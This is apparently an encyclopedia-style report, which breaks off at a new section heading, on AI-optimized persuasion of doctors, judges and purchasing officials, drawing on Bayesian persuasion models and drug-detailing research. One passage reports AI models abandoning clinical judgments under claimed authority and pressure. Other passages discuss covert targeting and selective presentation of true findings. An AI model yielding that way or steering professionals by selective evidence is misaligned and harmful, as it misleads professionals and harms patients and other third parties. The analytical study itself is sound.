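# AI-Optimized Persuasion of Doctors, Judges, Purchasing Officials and Other Professional Gatekeepers

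## Who the gatekeepers are and why influence on them differs from influence on the public

AI-optimized persuasion of professional gatekeepers is the use of AI systems to influence people whose decisions affect other people, such as doctors, judges and purchasing officials. An AI system might choose which doctors a sales representative should visit, write a supplier's email to a city's procurement office, or answer a judge's question about a point of law. In each case, the resulting decision affects someone other than the person being influenced.

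A gatekeeper is a professional whose decision gives something to other people or denies it to them. The third party is the person who bears the result, and the sponsor is the person or company that gains from the decision and pays to influence it. When a doctor chooses between two blood thinners, the patient is the third party, and the maker of either drug is a sponsor if it pays someone to argue for its drug. When a judge decides whether a defendant must wear an ankle monitor while waiting for trial, the defendant is the third party, and a company that rents out the monitors and promotes their use to courts is a sponsor. When an official picks the software for a school district, the pupils and taxpayers are the third parties, and a vendor that pays a sales team to win the contract is a sponsor.

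Influence counts as AI-optimized when an AI system selects the target, message, timing or channel to make a chosen decision more likely. A program that only corrects spelling in a brochure does not meet this definition. These terms do not imply that the influence is wrong. Doctors learn about new drugs partly from the companies that make them, courts depend on lawyers who are each paid by one side, and an official who never heard from suppliers would probably make poor purchases.

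### Four differences from persuading the public

Gatekeepers are few, and each decides for many people. Suppose a company wants to change which of two drugs 1,000 people take, and any one message has a 2% chance of changing the reader's mind (these figures are invented for illustration). If the 1,000 people are consumers who choose for themselves, the company sends 1,000 messages and can expect 20 people to switch. If they are the patients of a single doctor who chooses for all of them, the company sends one message, and the expected number of switches is still 20. The company can therefore spend a thousand times as much on that message for the same total cost. The risk also differs. The consumer campaign will nearly always produce between 11 and 29 switches, while the message to the doctor has a 98% chance of producing none and a 2% chance of switching all 1,000 patients. The company can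 reduce that risk by approaching many doctors.

Real medical practice is less extreme. Perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 patients have the relevant condition, and a persuaded doctor switches half of those. One contact with the doctor then yields 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 switches on average, 25 times the 0.02 expected from a message to one consumer who has the condition. More generally, the ratio is *n* × *q* / *p*, where *n* is the number of patients whose treatment changes if the doctor is persuaded, *q* is the chance of persuading the doctor and *p* is the chance of persuading a consumer. Professional skepticism would cancel the advantage of contacting the doctor only if it made the doctor 25 times as hard to persuade as a patient.

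Some groups of gatekeepers are small enough for a sponsor to study each member individually. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, counted 1,738 sitting US federal judges of the kinds they surveyed. Small numbers also make it harder for a sponsor to test messages. An online retailer can show two versions of an advertisement to a million shoppers and learn within hours which sells more, but a group of 1,738 judges is too small for a test on that scale.

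Sponsors can offset part of that disadvantage because gatekeepers decide repeatedly and their decisions leave records. A doctor writes prescriptions every working day, and drug companies can buy records of which drugs each named doctor prescribes. Many court rulings and contract awards are public. A sponsor can therefore compare a professional's decisions before and after a sales visit and estimate how much one more contact would change them. Retailers also track shoppers, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large compared with political persuasion, where the ballot is secret. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected AI to shift persuasive power toward whoever holds money, AI expertise and personal data, and a large drug company may well hold all three. Researchers and regulators can use the same records to look for the influence afterward.

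Gatekeepers also suffer less from their mistakes than other people do. Someone who buys a bad mattress has to sleep on it, but a doctor who prescribes a drug that costs more and works no better neither pays for it nor takes it, and may never learn it was a poor choice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, suggest that persuasion may work less well in real life than in the laboratory because real mistakes have greater consequences for the people who make them. Gatekeepers have less of this protection, but they do have some, since doctors face malpractice suits, higher courts reverse judges, auditors review purchases, and most professionals care about the people they serve.

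This split between who decides and who bears the consequences creates a problem for the usual definition of harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) separates harm in the process of manipulation, which subverts a person's reasoning, from harm in its outcome. It counts an outcome as harmful when the resulting change goes against the interests of the person the AI influenced. By that test, a doctor who prescribes a worse drug after a good dinner has suffered no harmful outcome, so a useful measure of harm for gatekeepers must also include harm to the patient.

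Training and professional duties help protect gatekeepers from influence. A doctor can critically evaluate a trial report that most patients could not follow. A judge usually has to give reasons for a decision and may not discuss a pending case privately with one side. Purchasing rules often require officials to score bids against criteria announced beforehand. Bengio and colleagues note that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the effect of any one source. There is little reason to expect equal protection across professions, since courtrooms are designed to include an opponent and sales visits to doctors' offices are not.

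### Informing, persuading, manipulating and inducing

A drug company can try to influence a doctor in several ways. It informs her when it passes on the results of a trial. It persuades her when it argues openly, with evidence that she can check, that the drug suits her older patients. It manipulates her when it presents a tiny benefit so that it looks large, or plays on her fear of a lawsuit to cut short her thinking. It induces her when it gives her a payment, gift or other thing of value to influence her choice. (The word "inducement" also has legal meanings, which vary by statute.)

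*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and this report follows that distinction. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An inducement such as a free lunch fits awkwardly into this scheme because it contains no argument but is too easy to resist to count as coercion, a term the paper reserves for "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence.

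These boundaries are hard to apply, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Selective use of true information makes the boundaries even harder to apply. Suppose an AI system has twenty true findings about a drug and picks the two most likely to move a particular doctor. Everything she reads would be true, but she could still end up with a false picture of the drug. One-sidedness alone is not enough to classify a message either, since Akbulut and colleagues gave one-sided information even to their control group, whose members read cards instead of talking to an AI.

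Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats manipulation as the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, but some philosophers deny that it has to be covert. A doctor knows that a drug representative is trying to sell her something, but she may not know that software chose her because her past prescriptions suggested she would respond. It is unclear whether this hidden selection turns an open sales pitch into manipulation.

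As *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out, persuasion toward healthier behavior may still rely on manipulative means, and a health service that wants doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics could use the same tricks as a company that wants them to prescribe more. For gatekeepers, two factual questions are often easier to answer than whether a message was manipulative: whether the professional could see who was paying and what the message left out, and whether the third party ended up better or worse off.

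### Three places where AI can enter

Much of the recent concern involves large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, which produce text such as an answer, an email or one side of a conversation. Developers train these models instead of writing rules for each reply. A network of simple calculating units predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the prediction is off. In a second stage, developers reward outputs that people rate highly and penalize others. This stage matters for persuasion because developers can reward nearly anything they can measure. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models became more persuasive after training on whether they had convinced the user.

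An ordinary statistical model can choose whom to target, without a language model. It can rank 10,000 doctors by predicted responsiveness, using their prescriptions and past sales visits. A human representative then makes the visit, so the doctor sees no AI.

AI can also write or speak the message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than both lay and expert persuaders, and warns that powerful actors could use it to replace the professional persuaders they now employ in text-based campaigns. The AI's advantage was much smaller months later, but this may matter less with gatekeepers, since a sponsor can write to the same doctor every week. It is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to professionals. The 10,101 participants in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, came from crowd-working platforms and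 gave their own views on public policy, finance and health.

The remaining entry point is the assistant that the gatekeeper consults. The gatekeeper starts the exchange, but a sponsor may try to buy advertising next to the answer or plant material where the assistant will find it. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats. The assistant's own judgment can also shift under pressure. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models changed their clinical judgments in response to claimed authority and repeated pressure, and did not reliably tell valid opinions from fabricated ones. An assistant can also tilt decisions by accident. Burtell and Woodside's definition of AI persuasion does not require intent, but this report does not count an accidental tilt as AI-optimized persuasion,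 because nobody chose the decision it favors.

### How many professionals already consult AI

The largest count of AI use among doctors comes from a study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital and published in JAMA on October 15, 2026. It covers OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions with links to sources. The platform is free to clinicians and earns its money from drug and device advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the platform received about 271 million questions in the two and a half years to June 2026 from 952,008 verified clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 by the end of the period. Physicians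 within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their share of the workforce.

Just over half (51.9%) of the questions that researchers sorted by purpose, using a language model, concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) gives a breakdown for physicians, which is more relevant to a sponsor. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of their questions, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis only 13.9%. Physicians sent 172.1 million questions in all, so if the classified questions are typical, about 81 million (47%) concerned treatment or drugs, the kind of choice a drug company would like to influence.

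Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties, with emergency medicine the highest. Training protects clinicians less on these questions, because a cardiologist who asks about a skin condition is less able to spot a bad answer, but these are also the questions where a good answer helps most.

The study describes how doctors used a single platform, but it did not measure whether the answers were right, whether doctors followed them or what happened to patients. Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) adds that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the JAMA Network licenses content to it. Those ties call for some caution, but the broad picture matches the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which has no such connection. In that survey, over 80%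 of 1,692 physicians reported using AI professionally, and nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

There is much less data on judges. Jaitley and colleagues wrote to 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4%, or about 25 judges, did so weekly or daily. Because so few replied, the 60% figure could be off by about nine percentage points either way by chance alone, and judges who answer a survey about AI may differ from those who ignore it. None of these surveys covers purchasing officials.

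No study has yet measured the whole process, from an AI system targeting or persuading a gatekeeper, to the changed decision, to the effect on a third party. The available evidence covers separate parts of it. Economic theory predicts when an expert who decides for someone else will be easy to sway, and prescription records show what doctors do after contact with drug companies, mostly through human representatives. Other research covers judges and purchasing officials, and company material describes how sponsors choose whom to approach. Experiments measure AI persuasion and how professionals handle AI advice, while separate tests examine the AI assistants themselves. Legal cases document software that influenced professional decisions, and statutes and policy evaluations bear on what can restrain such influence. Connecting this evidence requires inference, which is least reliable where a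 finding about human salespeople has to be used in place of one about AI.

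## Models of persuading an expert who decides for someone else

A sponsor can sway a fully rational expert without lying to her, even when she knows exactly what the sponsor wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed this with an example about a prosecutor and a judge, which economists have been extending since. "Bayesian" means that the judge updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, so the way evidence is presented can't mislead her. The example therefore isolates how much a sponsor can gain just by choosing which evidence to gather.

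### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge must convict or acquit. She wants equally to avoid wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of such defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and he must by law report the full result.

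The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if he orders a perfect test. He can get more convictions with a test that also flags some innocent people. Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, and the test flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent ones (a false alarm rate of 3/7). A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 30/60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions than this, because flagging a 31st innocent person would lower the probability to 30/61 and the judge would acquit everyone.

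More generally, if a share *p* of defendants is guilty and the judge convicts at probability *t* or above, the prosecutor's best investigation yields convictions in *p*/*t* of cases, as long as *p* is below *t*. Here that is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. A judge who demanded 90% certainty would convict only 0.3/0.9, or 33%, and about 3 of every 100 defendants would be wrongly convicted instead of 30. The standard of proof thus greatly limits persuasion. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs has no such standard and presumably picks whichever looks slightly better, which puts her threshold near one half.

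The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no worse off. She would have decided 70 of the 100 cases correctly by acquitting everyone, and she still decides 70 correctly after the investigation (40 acquittals and 30 convictions). But her 30 mistakes change from freeing guilty people to imprisoning innocent ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason. Harm to third parties can arise even when the gatekeeper is perfectly rational, whenever she weighs the two kinds of mistake differently from the people who bear them.

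The result depends on the strong assumptions that the prosecutor controls all the evidence, that the judge knows which tests he ordered, and that he cannot hide or distort the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the last assumption as realistic for American prosecutors, who must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and for drug trials, whose designs companies must register in advance. They also prove that a persuader gains at least as much under these assumptions as under any other form of communication, so 60% is a ceiling for this example, not a forecast. The judge can lower it by gathering her own evidence. Since a flagged defendant leaves her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, even a little extra information would improve her decisions.

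The prosecutor must also know what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the share of guilty defendants, although the judge does. Even a small error can lose him every conviction. If he designs his test for a share of 30% and the true share is 25%, a flagged defendant has a 44% chance of being guilty, which is too low for the judge to convict anyone. A cautious prosecutor would design for 25% and flag only a third of the innocent. If the true share is 30%, the judge then convicts 53 of every 100 defendants instead of 60, including 23 innocent people instead of 30. In this example, the prosecutor's ignorance of the judge's beliefs protects defendants, and better data about her would remove that protection.

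The prosecutor's strategy works because the judge's decision is yes or no, which gives the prosecutor a threshold to aim at. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is *α* times the socially best one plus (1 − *α*) times a fixed position he favors. He does best with a study that reveals everything if *α* is above one half, and with no study at all if it is below. A partly revealing study is never his best choice. Industry-funded studies nevertheless tend to favor the industry, which Kamenica and Gentzkow take as a sign that the audience is not fully rational, that lobbyists can distort results afterward, or that real payoffs differ from those in the model. Prescribing a drug or awarding a contract is closer to the judge's yes-or-no decision than to the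 politician's choice along a scale.

### What a rival persuader changes

Suppose a defense lawyer may order one more test after the prosecutor has finished. Of the 60 flagged defendants, 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. If the lawyer's test proves that one of them is guilty, 29 guilty and 30 innocent people remain. The probability that any one of them is guilty is then below one half, so the judge acquits all 59. A prosecutor who expects this has good reason to run a more revealing investigation, since the lawyer cannot undo solid proof.

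People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* compared a game with one persuader to a game in which two competing persuaders take turns revealing information publicly. Lone persuaders used a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the people they advised followed its results. Two competitors together revealed more than one persuader did, and the one who moved first relied less on the noisy test.

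Rivalry between sellers has a similar but limited effect. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several suppliers who each decide how much to reveal about the quality of their own proposal. Each supplier reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. A purchasing official should therefore expect to learn more with three bidders than with one, but not everything.

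Rivals also reveal only information on points where they disagree. Two companies that sell competing blood thinners point out each other's side effects, but neither gains from telling the doctor that a patient needs no drug. Often nobody argues for no treatment, or for a cheap generic that no company promotes.

### A model of sales visits to doctors

Kamenica and Gentzkow leave out payments, gifts and anything else that influences a decision without changing beliefs. Drug promotion often includes a meal, so a model of it has to let these in. The industry's name for promoting a drug to an individual doctor through a company representative is detailing. Marquardt and Ryan (2024), in *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising*, write the value that a doctor sees in prescribing a drug to a patient, compared with the next best treatment, as

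*u*(*D*) = *θD* + *μ*(*D*) − *ψσ*²(*D*)

where *D* is 1 if a representative has visited her and 0 if not. She prescribes the drug if she knows that it exists and *u* is above zero.

- *θ* is the direct effect of the visit. It covers brand loyalty, prestige and any other pull that has nothing to do with how well the drug works.
- *μ* is the doctor's best estimate of the drug's quality for this patient.
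- *σ*² is her uncertainty about that estimate, and *ψ* is how much she dislikes uncertainty.

A visit can therefore raise *u* by improving her opinion of the drug, by making her surer of it, or through *θ* alone. It can also introduce her to a drug she had never heard of.

A hypothetical example illustrates the learning part. A doctor thinks a new drug is slightly worse than her usual choice (*μ* = −1) and is quite unsure (*σ*² = 4). A representative brings evidence that puts the drug at +2. The evidence is as uncertain as her own opinion, so she gives the two equal weight. Her estimate rises to 0.5 and her uncertainty falls to 2. With *ψ* = 0.1, *u* rises from −1.4 to 0.3, and she starts prescribing even if *θ* is zero. A colleague with the same low opinion but much more experience (*σ*² = 1) gives the evidence a weight of only one fifth. Her *u* ends at −0.48, so she will not prescribe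 unless *θ* is larger than 0.48. A second visit to the first doctor, with fresh evidence of the same strength, raises her estimate by 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the first visit.

If visits work mainly by informing doctors, the model makes four predictions:

1. Doctors who did not know about the drug respond more.
2. Doctors with less experience of the drug respond more.
3. Doctors with too low an opinion of the drug respond more.
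4. Repeated visits to the same doctor have less and less effect.

A company seeking profit will visit a doctor when *π* × *V* × Δ*P* exceeds *c*, where *π* is the profit per prescription, *V* is the number of the doctor's patients who could take the drug, Δ*P* is how much the visit changes each patient's chance of getting it, and *c* is the cost of the visit. So if information is what persuades doctors, companies should seek out those who are unaware, inexperienced, pessimistic or not yet visited. According to Marquardt and Ryan, doctors' responses can reveal whether information plays any role, while companies' choices indicate whether it matters more than *θ*.

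### The test on eight new drugs

Marquardt and Ryan combined US records of company-paid meals with prescriptions under Medicare Part D, the public drug program for older and disabled people, from 2013 to 2019. They studied eight heavily promoted new drugs: three for chronic lung disease, three for diabetes, one for osteoporosis and one for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The middle half of the meals cost between $11 and $19.

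Companies choose to visit doctors who are likely to prescribe anyway, so comparing visited doctors with unvisited ones would be misleading. Marquardt and Ryan instead used the distance from each doctor's office to the nearest academic medical center with strict conflict-of-interest rules. Representatives visit fewer doctors near such centers, so distance affects the chance of a visit for reasons that should have little to do with the individual doctor. The method fails if distance affects prescribing in some other way, for instance if doctors near a strict center also pick up cautious habits from it.

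The first prediction got some support. A visit made doctors who had never prescribed the drug more likely to prescribe it, by between 4 percentage points (Tymlos, for osteoporosis) and 41 (Toujeo, for diabetes). But for five of the eight drugs, Marquardt and Ryan could not rule out that doctors who already used the drug responded just as strongly.

The other three predictions failed. For all eight drugs, doctors with more experience responded more to visits. So did doctors who already prescribed more than a benchmark. Marquardt and Ryan built this benchmark from the prescribing of doctors at strict academic centers and adjusted it for each doctor's mix of patients. The effect of visits on whether a doctor prescribed the drug at all also grew over time in nearly every case. For the lung drug Anoro, the effect was 11 percentage points in the year the drug entered the market, 16 a year later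 and 25 the year after that.

Companies behaved as if they knew this. They favored doctors with more experience of the drug. They also favored doctors who prescribed above the benchmark for five of the eight drugs, and favored those below it only for Tymlos. The preference for over-prescribers was small, though, at 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation above the benchmark. Past visits mattered far more. A company was 28 to 63 percentage points more likely to visit a doctor it had visited the year before than a similar doctor it had not visited.

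Marquardt and Ryan conclude that *θ* explains the pattern best. They considered two other explanations. If repeated visits worked as a costly signal that the drug is important, they would expect companies to pick doctors who prescribe too little. If some doctors simply learned faster than others, they would expect the fast learners to stop responding sooner. Their measure of over-prescribing is a weak point, since a doctor may be above the benchmark because the drug suits her patients in ways that Medicare records do not capture. In the journal version, they report limited support for learning as the main mechanism but do not rule it out.

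Other studies they cite found that visits did inform doctors. *Is pharmaceutical detailing informative?* (Huang, Shum and Tan, 2018) examined 227,282 prescriptions by 2,400 doctors around the launch of Crestor, a cholesterol drug whose label advised caution for older patients and reported higher blood levels of the drug in Asian patients. After the first visit from a Crestor representative, doctors became 5.3 percentage points more likely to prescribe it to patients outside those groups, but only about 2.6 points more likely to prescribe it to patients over 65. A purely promotional message should have raised both figures equally, so doctors had evidently heard something about the warning, even though the visits also increased prescribing to older patients.

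Shapiro (2016), in *Informational Shocks, Off-Label Prescribing and the Effects of Physician Detailing*, studied the antipsychotic Seroquel after two favorable findings about its side effects. After each finding, the drug's maker sent many more representatives to primary care doctors. The representatives could not reach everyone at once, so Shapiro could observe doctors who had the news available but had not yet been visited. He found no sign that the news alone raised their prescribing. After the second finding, each visit added about 0.15 prescriptions a month, nearly all for uses approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. This is consistent with busy doctors learning of research only when someone comes to tell them.

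These results can be reconciled. Seroquel's representatives had news to deliver, and Crestor's had a new drug with an unusual warning. The makers of the eight drugs Marquardt and Ryan studied completed no new post-launch trials during the period, so by the third or fourth lunch their representatives probably had little left to teach. Visits probably inform doctors when there is something new to say, and companies probably keep visiting after that because *θ* does not run out. The pattern may well differ between kinds of drug, since Marquardt and Ryan also cite work by Grennan and colleagues on heart drugs, in which companies targeted doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less than average.

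### What better targeting does

Responsiveness is how much a gatekeeper's decisions change after one more contact from a sponsor. Imagine ten doctors with 100 eligible patients each. Five of them shift 1% of their patients to the sponsor's drug after a visit, and the other five shift 9%. A company that can afford five visits and chooses doctors at random gets 25 extra prescriptions on average, because the average doctor shifts five patients. With the same drug, message and budget, a company that knows which five doctors respond more can visit only them and get 45.

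If the budget is flexible, the outcome also depends on costs. Suppose each extra prescription earns the company $50. A visit to a responsive doctor is then worth $450, a visit to an unresponsive one $50, and a visit to a doctor of unknown type $250.

| Cost of a visit | Company cannot tell the doctors apart | Company knows who responds |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | No visits, no extra prescriptions | 5 visits, 45 extra prescriptions |
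| $200 | 10 visits, 50 extra prescriptions | 5 visits, 45 extra prescriptions |
| $20 | 10 visits, 50 extra prescriptions | 10 visits, 50 extra prescriptions |

Whether better knowledge increases a company's influence depends on the cost of a visit. At $300 a visit, the knowledge makes a campaign worthwhile that would otherwise not happen. At $200, it lets the company skip five unprofitable visits, which raises profit from $500 to $1,250 but slightly reduces total influence. At $20, the company might as well contact everyone.

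Whether the 20 prescriptions in the fixed-budget example help patients depends on why the responsive doctors respond. Suppose the drug is the best choice for 30 of each doctor's 100 patients, and doctors give it first to those it suits best. One responsive doctor has barely heard of the drug and prescribes it to 15 patients. After a visit she prescribes it to 24, and all nine additional patients are better off. Another likes the company and already prescribes the drug to 40. After a visit he prescribes it to 49, and all nine additional patients would have done better on something else. The company earns the same $450 from each visit. Its rule for choosing doctors ignores patients' benefit, so an AI system that follows the rule will not distinguish between the two doctors. Marquardt and Ryan's findings suggest that doctors like the second one are common among those who respond, but they did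 not measure patients' health.

AI could change at least three quantities in this model. The most obvious is *c*, the cost per contact. An email written by a language model costs far less than a visit, and if the cost is low enough, contacting even doctors who hardly respond is profitable. But an email doesn't include a free lunch or time with someone the doctor knows, so *θ* may fall too.

AI could also help a company estimate Δ*P* for each doctor. Commercial systems for ranking doctors already exist, so how much AI adds depends on how good the company's current targeting is. If its representatives already know their territory, the company might be getting 40 of the possible 45 prescriptions, and perfect prediction would then add five more rather than 20.

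The third quantity is the fit between message and doctor, which changes Δ*P*. If a better message made the five unresponsive doctors shift 5% of their patients instead of 1%, a visit to each would be worth $250, and the company would start visiting them even at $200 a visit. Content matters in ordinary sales calls. *Drug Detailing and Doctors' Prescription Decisions* analyzed 59,814 sales calls for statins, the class of cholesterol drugs that includes Crestor, and predicted prescriptions better when it accounted for what the representatives discussed. Discussing what a drug was approved for and who should not take it worked better for established brands in the six months after a generic competitor arrived than at other times.

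A better fit can help patients if it means giving the doctor evidence about the kind of people she treats. The danger is that a system may pass on only its most persuasive findings. That would break Marquardt and Ryan's assumption that what the doctor hears is accurate on average. If she does not know how the system picked the findings, it would also break Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption that the judge knows which tests the prosecutor ordered. She could then no longer discount the message correctly, however good she is at statistics.

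Professional pride may weaken some of this persuasion. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) models an AI adviser and a decision-maker who cares about looking competent. The adviser could improve the decisions of less able professionals, but they may resist its advice because deferring to a machine signals low ability. Such resistance would make both a sponsor's AI and an honest one less persuasive.

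## What prescription records show about drug promotion to doctors

Doctors who accept money or meals from drug companies have higher prescription costs than doctors who do not. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, matched the 2013 Medicare prescriptions of 725,169 US physicians with a public register of company payments. Companies had paid 47% of these physicians in the second half of that year, and half of those paid received $138 or less. In each of 12 specialties, physicians who received larger payments had higher drug costs per patient. Drug costs for the fifth who received the most were between $27 (general surgeons) and $2,931 (neurologists) higher per patient than for unpaid colleagues in the same specialty.

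Perlis and Perlis acknowledge that these differences do not show what effect the payments had. A neurologist who treats many people with multiple sclerosis prescribes expensive drugs even if no company buys her lunch, and the makers of those drugs have good reason to seek her out. Doctors with academic posts may also use newer drugs and have more dealings with companies. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if the payments had no effect.

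### Comparing doctors with themselves

Suppose a representative visits Dr. A, whose monthly prescriptions for a drug then rise from 20 to 22. Nobody visits Dr. B, whose count rises from 5 to 6 over the same months. Dr. A now writes 16 more prescriptions a month than Dr. B, but wrote 15 more before the visit. Dr. B's increase of 1 suggests that some of Dr. A's increase of 2 would have happened anyway, perhaps because of a favorable journal article, so the best estimate of the visit's effect is 1 extra prescription a month.

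Economists call this method fixed effects. It compares each doctor with her own baseline, so anything constant about her, such as her specialty, the size of her practice or her liking for new drugs, does not influence the comparison. An adjustment for each month also removes changes that affect all doctors alike.

The method fails if a doctor's circumstances change just as the company changes its behavior toward her. Dr. A might take over a retiring colleague's patients in March, and a representative who hears about it might start visiting in April. Dr. A's extra prescriptions would then look like the result of the visits.

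A natural experiment can solve this problem by using a change outside the subjects' control in place of random assignment. Marquardt and Ryan's comparison by distance from strict academic centers worked this way. However, a natural experiment measures the effect only on doctors whose contact with companies depended on the change, and those doctors may respond more or less than the average doctor.

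### How much one more visit changes prescribing

Mizik and Jacobson (2004), in *Are Physicians “Easy Marks”?*, applied fixed effects to 24 months of records on 74,075 US doctors and three widely prescribed drugs. A manufacturer supplied the data on condition that the company and the drugs stayed anonymous. Mizik and Jacobson estimated how many new prescriptions a visit added in the same month and in each of the next six. They also allowed for habit, since a doctor who prescribes a drug more this month tends to keep doing so. The total effect of a visit is

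*B* / (1 − *R*)

where *B* is the sum of the direct effects over the seven months and *R* is the share of a change in prescribing that carries over into later months. For Drug A, prescribed mainly by psychiatrists, *B* was 0.415 and *R* was 0.734, which gives 0.415/0.266 = 1.56 extra new prescriptions per visit.

| Drug | Average new prescriptions per doctor per month | Extra new prescriptions per visit | Visits needed for one extra new prescription |
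|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.2 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 8.8 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| C | 2.3 | 0.15 | 6.5 |

Free samples had a smaller effect. It took about 6 extra samples of Drug A, 25 of Drug B or 73 of Drug C to produce one new prescription.

Mizik and Jacobson conclude that doctors are "tough sells". They had no data on competitors' visits, although they give reasons to think the omission made little difference. A modest effect can still be profitable, because a representative may promote up to three drugs in one visit and each new prescription brings two or three refills. They estimate that visits made money for Drug A but lost money for the other two drugs. They suggest that companies may keep sending representatives partly because their rivals do.

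Earlier studies without a baseline for each doctor found much larger effects. Mizik and Jacobson calculate that one of them, by Gonul and colleagues, implied that 10% more visits would raise the chance of a prescription by about 4%. Mizik and Jacobson's own figures for the year after a visit imply that new prescriptions increase by 1.7% for Drug A, 0.7% for Drug B and 1.2% for Drug C.

Datta and Dave (2016) found a similarly small effect in *Effects of Physician-Directed Pharmaceutical Promotion on Prescription Behaviors*, which used a nationally representative sample of 150,000 doctors over 24 months. In the single class of drugs they studied, 10% more visits raised new prescriptions for the promoted drug by 0.6%. They conclude that most of the observed link between promotion and sales comes from companies' choice of whom to visit.

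Datta and Dave also found that visits increased demand for the promoted brand but had no substantial effect on demand for the drug class as a whole, so companies were mostly taking patients from one another. Whether a patient gains or loses from such a switch depends on how the two drugs compare in quality and price. Visits had more effect on whether a doctor prescribed the drug at all than on how often prescribers did so.

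### Payments, and the colleagues of paid doctors

Drug companies usually own the records of their representatives' visits to doctors, so many researchers use the public register of payments instead. Carey, Lieber and Miller, for example, followed the same doctors in Medicare Part D as their payments changed, and found that doctors prescribed more of the drugs they received payments for. But when Staiger, Velasquez and colleagues (2026) compared the register with one company's visit records in *The Detailing Margin*, they found that fewer than 40% of the doctors visited had a reportable payment from the company in the same year. Studies of payments therefore miss many visits, and some of the doctors they treat as unexposed to promotion had probably met a representative.

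Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch?*, studied company payments to doctors connected with a major class of heart drugs. Their natural experiment relied on conflict-of-interest rules at academic medical centers, which also affect payments to doctors elsewhere. Payments influenced some doctors more than others, and companies targeted those who responded strongly.

*Physician-Industry Interactions* (Chatterji, Grennan and colleagues, 2018), an early version of this work, estimated that a payment increased prescriptions for the promoted statin by 73% on average. About 90% of the interactions were meals, according to Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor Shouldn’t Accept That Sandwich*.

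The 73% increase and the tiny responses that Datta and Dave found measure different things. The 73% compares a doctor who receives a payment with the same doctor receiving none, while Datta and Dave's result concerns slightly more visits to doctors who mostly get some already. Penn LDI also reports that the 73% came mainly from cardiologists who prescribed the drug at low or moderate rates, so it may amount to only a few extra prescriptions per doctor. A cardiologist who goes from 3 prescriptions a month to 5, for example, has increased by 67%.

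Payments can also influence doctors who never received them. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, studied payments and prescriptions for anticoagulants, often called blood thinners. Most of the promotional spending went to a few physicians as large compensation payments. After such a payment, both the paid physician and that physician's peers prescribed more of the marketed drug. Over three years, payments raised prescriptions for the marketed anticoagulants by 23%, and a quarter of that increase came through peers.

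Peer effects make all the other effects harder to measure. If an unpaid doctor copies a paid colleague's prescribing, comparing the two will understate the payment's effect. Peer effects also matter for targeting, since the most valuable doctor to persuade may be one with many colleagues and few patients.

### Cancer drugs that guidelines discourage

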